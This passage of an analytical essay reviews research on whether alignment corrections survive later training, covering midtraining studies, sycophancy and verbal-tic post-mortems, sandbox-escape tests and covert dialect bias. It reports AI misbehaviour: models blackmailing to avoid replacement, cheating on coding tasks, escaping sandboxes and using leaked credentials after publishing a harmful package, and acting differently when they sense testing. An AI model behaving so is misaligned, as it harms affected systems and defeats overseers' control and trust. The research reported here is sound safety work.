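These fine-tuning results depended heavily on help from the model's provider, which the researchers assumed controlled the process. The provider mixed about 30 of the model's original SFT examples into the new data and started every response with the marker that opens a verdict, so the model could hardly avoid giving one. Removing both forms of help raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. The ordinary models, with only the SFT examples mixed in, had exceeded 75% after harmful fine-tuning.

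So reflection in pretraining made the correction easier to maintain, but someone still had to maintain it. A company can do this if it offers fine-tuning through its own service, but not if anyone can download the model's weights and fine-tune it themselves.

### Midtraining followed by reasoning training

These models were all small, and none had the long reinforcement learning that reasoning models go through. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes much closer to real practice. The researchers trained a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents, about 340 million tokens. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about misbehaving ones, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on maths, code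 and reasoning questions.

The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect. They then tested the models on cases less and less like what the documents described.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*. On seven chat tests that were more varied, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same in five. In the other two, the good-AI model did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement, while the bad-AI model did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

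The effect was therefore real but context-bound. A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked.

On every chat test, training on either set of documents left the model at least as well aligned as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, however the AI in the story behaves. This fits the odd result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where documents about misbehaving AIs ended up helping. A developer who compared only good documents with no documents could easily credit the good behavior in them for an improvement that came from the subject itself.

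Alignment scores rose during reinforcement learning on every chat test except the one for blackmail, even though none of the training was for safety. This is good evidence against the view that capability training always erodes alignment. It is weaker evidence against Larsen's hypothesis, because the later capability training did affect behaviour more than the documents had. On the multiple-choice questions, scores stayed flat or fell slightly for two of the models.

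I think the rise is only weakly reassuring, because these models had no safety training to lose, so the experiment doesn't show that an existing correction would have survived. Better reasoning may simply have helped the models identify what a good answer looks like or detect that they were being tested. OpenAI says it did not control for the second possibility.

### A few contrary examples

The studies so far mostly followed the early correction with training that didn't directly oppose it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, included a small amount of later training that did. Neither Plaut nor He and colleagues tested useful training that happens to favour the fault in a few places, and this study comes close to that test.

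The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow a charter of seven rules, loosely based on egalitarian principles, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one kind of clerk or the other. After basic instruction tuning, they trained it with SFT on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. They wanted to know what the model would do when the motives led to different choices.

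| Midtrained to | Followed its midtraining, no contrary examples | With 164 contrary examples (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Minimise cost | 92% | 46% |

The first column is impressive because the fine-tuning data favoured neither motive, so the documents determined which one prevailed. But replacing only 164 examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens about the charter.

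A clerk who follows the charter gets 98% of the new fine-tuning data right, while one who minimises cost gets all of it right. Training therefore slightly favours minimising cost, and the other examples do nothing to counter this. The result fits the idealised calculation, in which a small difference in reward determines the outcome if nothing opposes it and training goes on long enough. The contrary examples also shifted behaviour much further towards low cost than towards the charter, perhaps partly because "pick the cheapest" is easier to learn than seven rules. If so, corrections that require judgement may be at a disadvantage, since the fault is often simpler than the correction.

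Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. In conversation, the two charter-trained models showed equal knowledge of the rules and stated a preference for following them about equally often, though one now mostly did not follow them.

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in place of SFT, using a Gemma 4 model and assignments that still didn't distinguish the two motives. After SFT, charter documents raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points over a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. When the model did reason, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Similarly, OpenAI's documents may have had little effect after reinforcement learning because the model still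 had the information but no longer acted on it.

Another of their experiments tested whether documents can make up for gaps in later training. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's rules and left two out. Charter documents raised obedience to those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. In a separate test with an invented version of Python, models followed the rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate less as it continued. That looks like erosion of the earlier training, although reading a lot of code that never uses a rule may also teach a model not to use it.

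Most of these experiments used a single run per condition, and a shipping clerk's charter is very different from honesty or care for people. Pretraining text contains many reasons to value honesty and none to value this charter, so a real correction might be harder to undo. Even so, the amount of contrary data was tiny, and a developer would find it very hard to guarantee that training data is 98% clean rather than 97%.

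### Keeping the correction in the mix

Developers can instead correct the model during reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard OpenAI reinforcement learning mix with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. Their baseline used the same amount of compute but trained only on the standard mix.

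The model with the 5% beat the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations that it had not trained on, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three regressions were statistically significant. The model also matched or beat the baseline on every reported capability test.

The gains extended to tasks very different from the training data. When the 5% consisted only of health conversations, the model still cheated less on impossible coding tasks, and its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

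To test whether the new conversations helped simply by being varied and realistic, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for generic helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on the reward. A developer who adds difficult ethical situations to training but grades responses for user satisfaction should expect little benefit.

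The new model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But refusals don't explain the improvement, because the new model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at cases where both models answered.

To test whether the improvement would last, they fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice, which often produces emergent misalignment. The table shows how much each score fell.

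| Evaluation | Model before any of this RL | Model after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's own alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the second. The comparison is seriously flawed, because the first model was a snapshot from before reinforcement learning, not the compute-matched baseline that the researchers used elsewhere. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might make *any* behaviour harder to shift, in which case the beneficial traits would explain little of the difference. Running the same fine-tuning on the compute-matched baseline would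 settle the question.

Their prompting test did use the right baseline. Telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling them to be a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the new model had not just become harder to steer in general. This suggests that the traits add some resistance of their own, at least to prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

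Neither test covers the most ordinary threat, which is that the developer drops the 5% and continues training on the other 95%. The 5% was present throughout the run, so nobody knows how long its benefits would last without it. The idealised calculation suggests keeping it, which would take up only 5% of the training mix, with no measured loss of capability.

### Reasons as well as rules

Anthropic has changed the content of its corrections as well as their place in training. Its 2022 method used principles drawn at random from a short list. The constitution it published in January 2026 keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases but replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. For example, Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight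 over its other aims because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it.

The design is based on the hypothesis that a model that has learned the reason for a rule may be able to work out what to do in cases the rule's writers did not foresee. Anthropic had not shown this when it published the constitution, but has since tested parts of the hypothesis.

In fictional dilemmas, the Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer or sabotage a rival's research to protect themselves or their goals. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated the responses again with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values and ethics, and removed those instructions before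 training. With these new examples, in which the AI also explained why it resisted, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

A less similar dataset, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked even better for its size. Training on 3 million tokens of it brought the rate down to about 1%, while the same result took about 85 million tokens of the original dilemmas. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, since the rate was 19% without it.

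These effects are large, but they don't show that the reasons themselves caused them. The rewritten answers were probably also more varied and better in other ways. Huang and colleagues found that varied corrections last longer than narrow ones even when they contain no ethical reasoning. A cleaner test would match the answers for length, variety and quality, and change only whether they included reasons.

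Kutasov and colleagues also moved the correction earlier. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of admirable AIs, then gave it SFT on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. This training generalized to situations unlike the training text much better than OpenAI's documents did. However, the content was different, and so was the later training. OpenAI's models had long reinforcement learning for reasoning, while these had only a light round of SFT.

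To test persistence, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and trained them all further with reinforcement learning. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that the more aligned versions "maintained that lead over the run". But this reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness, so the result shows that an early lead can last when later training has the same aim, not that the constitution would withstand training that works against it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

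A direct test, still missing, would start with two equally well-behaved models, one corrected with bare examples and the other with explanations, and give both the same long run of capability training with a few contrary examples mixed in. Anthropic hasn't reported such an experiment. In separate work on using AI agents to fix alignment failures, Anthropic again says it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until someone runs the comparison, the charter-trained shipping clerks are a reason for caution, since they could still recite and endorse their principles after they had largely stopped following them.

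## What deployed models show from one version to the next

Few of the controlled experiments come close to the full training of a frontier model, and only the developers can say what happens there. Their reports can describe one model in detail, but they can't show how it would have behaved without a particular change, because developers change many things at once between versions. Developers also choose which faults to write about.

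Two reports from OpenAI each describe a fault that grew from one version to the next. One fault was a harmless verbal habit, and the other was GPT-4o's flattery. Many published alignment scores, however, have improved.

### How the goblins spread

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit, which no test score or training metric had revealed. Users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

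Mentions of these creatures rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

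A playful instruction could account for some of this by itself. To check whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If creature words had no effect on the reward, that figure would be about half. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, but even a small difference can have a large effect if training applies it often enough.

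This didn't explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instruction, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the instruction was present. OpenAI therefore tracked responses with and without the instruction over the course of training, and found that creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. In the idealised calculation, a reward multiplies the odds of a behaviour only on the prompts it covers, but here the odds rose by about the same factor on the other prompts too.

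This kind of spread may explain how training for beneficial traits improved behaviour on tasks the training never included. But it could also cause a reward for style in one product feature to weaken a correction in conversations that never use that feature.

OpenAI says the habit can also grow when developers reuse some of a model's responses as SFT data, because a later model learns to imitate the tic and then produces more of it. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

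GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Reused text in the SFT data could be enough to sustain the habit, but the Nerdy reward alone could also explain the rise if GPT-5.5's training still included it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did, though training had begun before OpenAI found the cause of the habit. OpenAI also reports no run that varied either the reward or the SFT data while keeping the other fixed.

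### Suppressing the habit and removing its cause

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped as a result. The drop doesn't require a change in the model's weights, because users had stopped sending the instruction that led to most of the mentions. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins as often as everyone else did, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds.

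OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of six named creatures, or any other animal or creature, unless clearly relevant to the user's request. It suppresses mentions of the creatures without changing the model's tendency to mention them. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back.

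Only the remaining measures dealt with the cause. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. In the idealised calculation, removing a reward doesn't undo its effects, so a model that has learned the habit keeps it until something penalises it. The two measures should therefore work best on a new model that starts from a checkpoint without the habit and trains on the filtered data. OpenAI gives no results for such a model.

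The filter also had to cover more than the two creatures OpenAI first noticed, or the raccoons and pigeons would have stayed in the data. A developer can search for creature names, but can't use a word list to detect that a model has become slightly more willing to accept a false premise.

In the goblin case, a reward that OpenAI introduced for another purpose changed behaviour well outside its intended setting, and the company needed two investigations, months apart, to find it. This is good evidence about the underlying pressures, but it doesn't test whether an output-level correction wears off, because OpenAI never reports training a model to avoid goblins.

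### The GPT-4o rollback

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is closer to the main question because OpenAI says it weakened an existing restraint on sycophancy. OpenAI reported in its post-mortem that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's first explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its post-mortem three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had also seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so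 broadly.

The idealised calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model flatters in 2% of its replies, that $\beta=0.25$, and that each of three changes gives flattery an extra reward of 0.25. Each change alone would raise the rate to about 5%, which a tester might overlook. All three together would raise it to 29%, because the rewards add up and each one multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7.

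OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of users given the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it.

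The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the fault. The metrics OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If flattery earns good ratings, it both raises the reward in training and improves the test result.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. As with the goblins, OpenAI changed the prompt first because that is the fastest thing to change. But the rollback replaced the weights, so OpenAI could remove the cause without identifying it. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, and it worked only because OpenAI had an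 acceptable earlier version.

The post-mortem gives no sycophancy score for the withdrawn version, the one before it or the one OpenAI restored. OpenAI's later tests found GPT-5 less sycophantic than the latest GPT-4o, but they didn't include the April model, so they can't show how much the update changed sycophancy.

It's also uncertain whether any correction wore off during further training. If the update started again from the base model, the April version may have learned to flatter because the new mix of rewards restrained flattery less. The case therefore supports the prediction that behaviour depends on what training rewards, but provides very little evidence about elasticity.

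### Scores that improve

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested OpenAI's released models on realistic conversations covering seven of their fifteen beneficial traits. The overall score rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The models remained relatively weak on openness to correction and on transparency about what they know and how they reason.

If capability training inevitably wore alignment away, we might expect scores to fall from one version to the next. But developers also improve their alignment training between versions, so a rising score shows only that those improvements have outweighed any erosion on the traits measured. GPT-5.5 also shows that a good overall score can leave out a lot, since mentions of goblins multiplied in the same generation of models.

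Anthropic has reported a much sharper improvement in how its models behave in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test that gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox, such as a credential or a file, would help the model finish, but the model was not told that it could leave.

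*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for Siren, which has more than 1,700 scenarios, and for a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800. "Misaligned use" means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Mythos is Anthropic's restricted-access line of models.

| Model | Used outside material (escape evaluation) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
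|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

(The range in the last column covers the 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 together.)

Both tests show a large improvement that is too consistent to be noise. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found there.

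The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, every model became 68–96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Removing instructions to search thoroughly, or text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models tested. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points.

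So a developer can change the behaviour a great deal without changing the weights. The Codex instruction about goblins does this too, but the boundary rules also give the model information it may have lacked about what it is allowed to do. Some of the reaching outside those boundaries may therefore come from unclear permissions, which clearer instructions can properly fix.

Anthropic also combined the rules with a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and with auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that misaligned use then fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. With these protections, the worst model in the table did better than the newest ones without them. A company that tested only its finished product could therefore miss a large difference between the underlying models.

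Anthropic has not fully worked out why the newer models do better. According to 杨, its researchers think that SFT data and reinforcement learning tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped, along with factors they have not yet identified.

### An unusually bad starting point

The fall from 39% to 3.1% looks less like a long-term trend in light of what Mythos 5 did during security exercises. Anthropic's alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during these exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

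Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also did so badly on tests of related behaviours that Anthropic calls it an apparent outlier.

All six models in Siren are Mythos 5 or later, so we can't tell from its results whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better than the models before Mythos 5 or has only returned to their level. If Mythos 5 was unusually bad, we would expect a later model to behave better even if Anthropic's methods had not improved, and a comparison that starts with Mythos 5 would exaggerate the trend.

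Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree. The company has since added tests for the behaviours in the incidents, and it now runs Siren on new models before deployment to help decide what to address. This is sensible, but it makes later scores harder to interpret. If a developer keeps fixing the faults a test finds, results on that test will improve whether or not the model improves in ways the test doesn't cover. Mythos 5.2 may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares this with 32–36% for three earlier models.

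### Other measures moved the other way

Opus 5.5 has one of the best sandbox scores, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated when tested as an agent without its production safeguards. In ordinary chat, it gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on the topic of biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

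Mythos 5.1 also had mixed results. It was among the models with the lowest rates of biased reasoning, Anthropic's term for interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. But Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

New models commonly improve on some alignment evaluations but not others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations and calculated how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models. The average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This was higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but a model's improvement on one is a poor guide to how it did on another. A developer can therefore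 truthfully report that alignment scores are rising overall while several of the behaviors that fine-tuning corrected are getting worse.

What developers choose to publish can also bias the evidence in either direction. They write post-mortems when they notice that something went wrong, so a correction that held through five versions is unlikely to get one. Announcements of new models, however, tend to emphasise what improved.

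A change in how often a product refuses requests may have nothing to do with the model's training. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has stricter classifiers, which are separate systems that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older Opus model answers instead. Users who notice fewer refusals could mistake this change in the classifiers for Claude's alignment training wearing off.

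### Following the fault through training

Some better evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation into the cause of the Mythos 5 incident, which tracked biased reasoning during reinforcement learning instead of comparing models trained with different recipes. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic takes this to suggest that its training tasks do not directly reward biased reasoning. It also found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from training.

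The second finding comes from deliberately changing the training mix, so it is better evidence about cause than any of the trends between versions. It agrees with the idealised calculation and with Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment.

The steady rate in training counts against the idea that reinforcement learning gradually wears down this part of a model's alignment, but it doesn't explain why the Mythos 5 incident was so severe. Anthropic found no single root cause. The fault may have come from an earlier stage of training, or the training tasks may have given the model few chances to show it. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within its permitted scope. If the training tasks also lacked such situations, the rate of biased reasoning in the transcripts could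 have stayed steady and modest while the model's behaviour in those situations got much worse.

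## Does the suppressed behaviour move into subtler forms?

A developer can track a fault through training only if they can measure it, and a correction may leave behind a subtler form of the fault that graders don't notice. If that form was there all along (residue), the developer has more work to do, but if it grew because of the correction (displacement), more of the same correction could make it worse.

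Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the gap between the obvious and subtle forms alone, because the gap widens whenever the obvious form becomes less common. They also need to know how common the subtle form was before the correction. Even with that baseline, some of the subtle form's growth may only be the renormalisation seen in the two-fault calculation.

Most of the relevant experiments concern racial bias, because psychologists and linguists already had ways to measure the kind that people don't express openly.

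### Hofmann's two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) established this line of research with *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They created a text version of the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up".

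They then put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. The covert association between an adjective $x$ and the dialect is the average log ratio over the $n$ pairs:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p\big(x\mid v(t_i^{\text{AAE}})\big)}{p\big(x\mid v(t_i^{\text{SAE}})\big)}$$

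Here $v(t)$ is the prompt containing text $t$. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The prompt never mentions race and the two texts mean the same thing, so only the dialect can cause a difference. For the overt measure, the prompts were directly about African Americans.

The two measures gave opposite results. GPT-4's top adjectives on the overt measure included "passionate", "intelligent" and "brilliant", while those on the covert measure included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The covert associations also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English.

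Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. Their favourability scale runs from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | < 0.05 |
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 | < 0.001 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
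| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 | 0.6 |

The gap between overt and covert favourability more than doubled from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, from 0.93 to 2.08. Covert favourability rose slightly, so the gap widened only because the overt stereotypes became more favourable. This is what we would expect if covert prejudice was left over from before, rather than overt prejudice moving into a covert form. Hofmann and colleagues also suggest that human feedback is associated with stronger covert prejudice, but the increase from 0.153 to 0.187 is well within the noise. With so few measurements, a moderate increase could have gone undetected. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in ways other than human feedback.

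They also explain dialect prejudice as what remains after training suppresses overt racism. People generally know about overt racism, so developers filter it out of the training data and raters mark it down. Few people know about dialect prejudice, and nothing in the usual training process works against it.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same thing when it followed two small Llama 3.2 models through successive steps of alignment training. Explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly the same. This comparison is cleaner because each model was compared with earlier versions of itself, so differences in pretraining can't explain the result.

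### The best case for displacement

Only one of these comparisons, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), found a large increase in the covert form. It tested the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B with 9,232 prompts. The explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed that, say, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The implicit prompts asked it to match up the same words.

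Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the aligned one. Implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, on a scale where 50% means no bias.

The rise depended on how the model interpreted "black" and "white". When the prompt said that they were colours, the aligned model's score was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the prompt instead used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score was only 38.5%. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that alignment training made the model less likely to read an ambiguous "black" as a reference to race, so it did not apply its learned caution about race.

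The researchers looked for this inside Llama 3 8B by copying the activations for the ambiguous words into a separate question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, while those from the base model did not strongly favour either.

This rise would be displacement, as defined here, if suppressing explicit bias had caused it. There are several reasons to doubt that it did.

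- The two models differ by the whole of post-training, most of which had nothing to do with race.
- The base model's 49.6% on the explicit test is about what guessing would give. Post-training teaches a model to answer such questions consistently, and that alone could turn a mild lean of 64% into a nearly constant one, especially as the researchers always took the model's most likely output.
- The aligned 8B model had an implicit bias of 97.3%, higher than the 70B model's, although its explicit bias was still 61.1%. If suppressing the explicit form drove up the implicit one, the model with less suppression should have had less implicit bias.

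The result for names also suggests a different description. In the same word-matching task, bias was low when the words clearly referred to people of a particular race. This looks more like context-bound suppression, in which the correction works where the model recognises the subject and fails where it doesn't. (The failures that Dubiński and colleagues brought back with a trigger prompt are another example.)

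Reducing explicit bias doesn't have to increase implicit bias. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race. When they trained only the early layers, implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 42.3% and explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. A developer who knows about implicit bias can apparently reduce both at once with the same kind of output-level training.

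*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a correction, because only the correction changed. Across ten models, reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, frequently increased others, and sometimes did more harm than good. The results show that biases are connected closely enough for displacement to happen. But the four techniques were prompts, edits to the model, and adjustments to its activations or output scores, and ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect.

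### Dialect bias in newer models

Covert dialect bias also appears in newer models than those Hofmann and colleagues tested. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open-weight models the beginnings of real tweets in African American English, then compared how they scored an ending in the same dialect and one in standard English. All six leaned towards standard English. The preference was strongest after constructions such as "ain't nobody".

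The researchers also compared remedies, including LoRA fine-tuning and steering, which adds a "dialect" direction to the activations while the model is running. Steering achieved about twice the improvement of the best alternative. It doesn't change the weights, so the tendency is still there if someone turns the steering off.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether targeted fine-tuning can reduce the covert form of dialect bias. They reused Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs of tweets, but asked models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Models rated tweets in African American English worse on nearly every trait. The differences generally grew when models rated both versions side by side, which is worrying for anyone using a model to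 rank job applicants.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give each dialect tweet the same score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the average difference shrank for about half the traits and grew for the rest. In side-by-side ratings it shrank for four traits and grew for eight, though these changes were mostly smaller.

The side-by-side result looks partly like displacement, because the training used only single ratings and bias in side-by-side comparisons got worse on most traits. But bias also got worse on some traits in single ratings, so a simpler explanation is that the correction was unreliable. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same tweets, with the model's own original scores, would show how much of the increase came from fine-tuning itself.

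Kondapally and colleagues also dispute that alignment has dealt with overt bias. When the prompt named each tweet's dialect, two of the three models became more biased in side-by-side ratings. Hofmann and colleagues tested overt bias differently, by asking about African Americans as a group. Both findings could be right, because a model may have learned to speak well of a group when asked directly without learning to ignore a dialect label when it rates someone's writing.

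Safety behaviour shows a similar split. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) analysed over 24,000 responses from two open-weight models. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. When the request was worded in African American English or Singlish instead, refusals fell almost to zero, and answers on sensitive topics, particularly politics and religion, were more negative. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves, so real speakers might get different results. Haq and Saldías think safety training has tied caution to explicit words for identity. If so, this is another case of context-bound suppression, but they tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether the less guarded answers became more common during alignment.

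### Safe answers with unsafe reasoning

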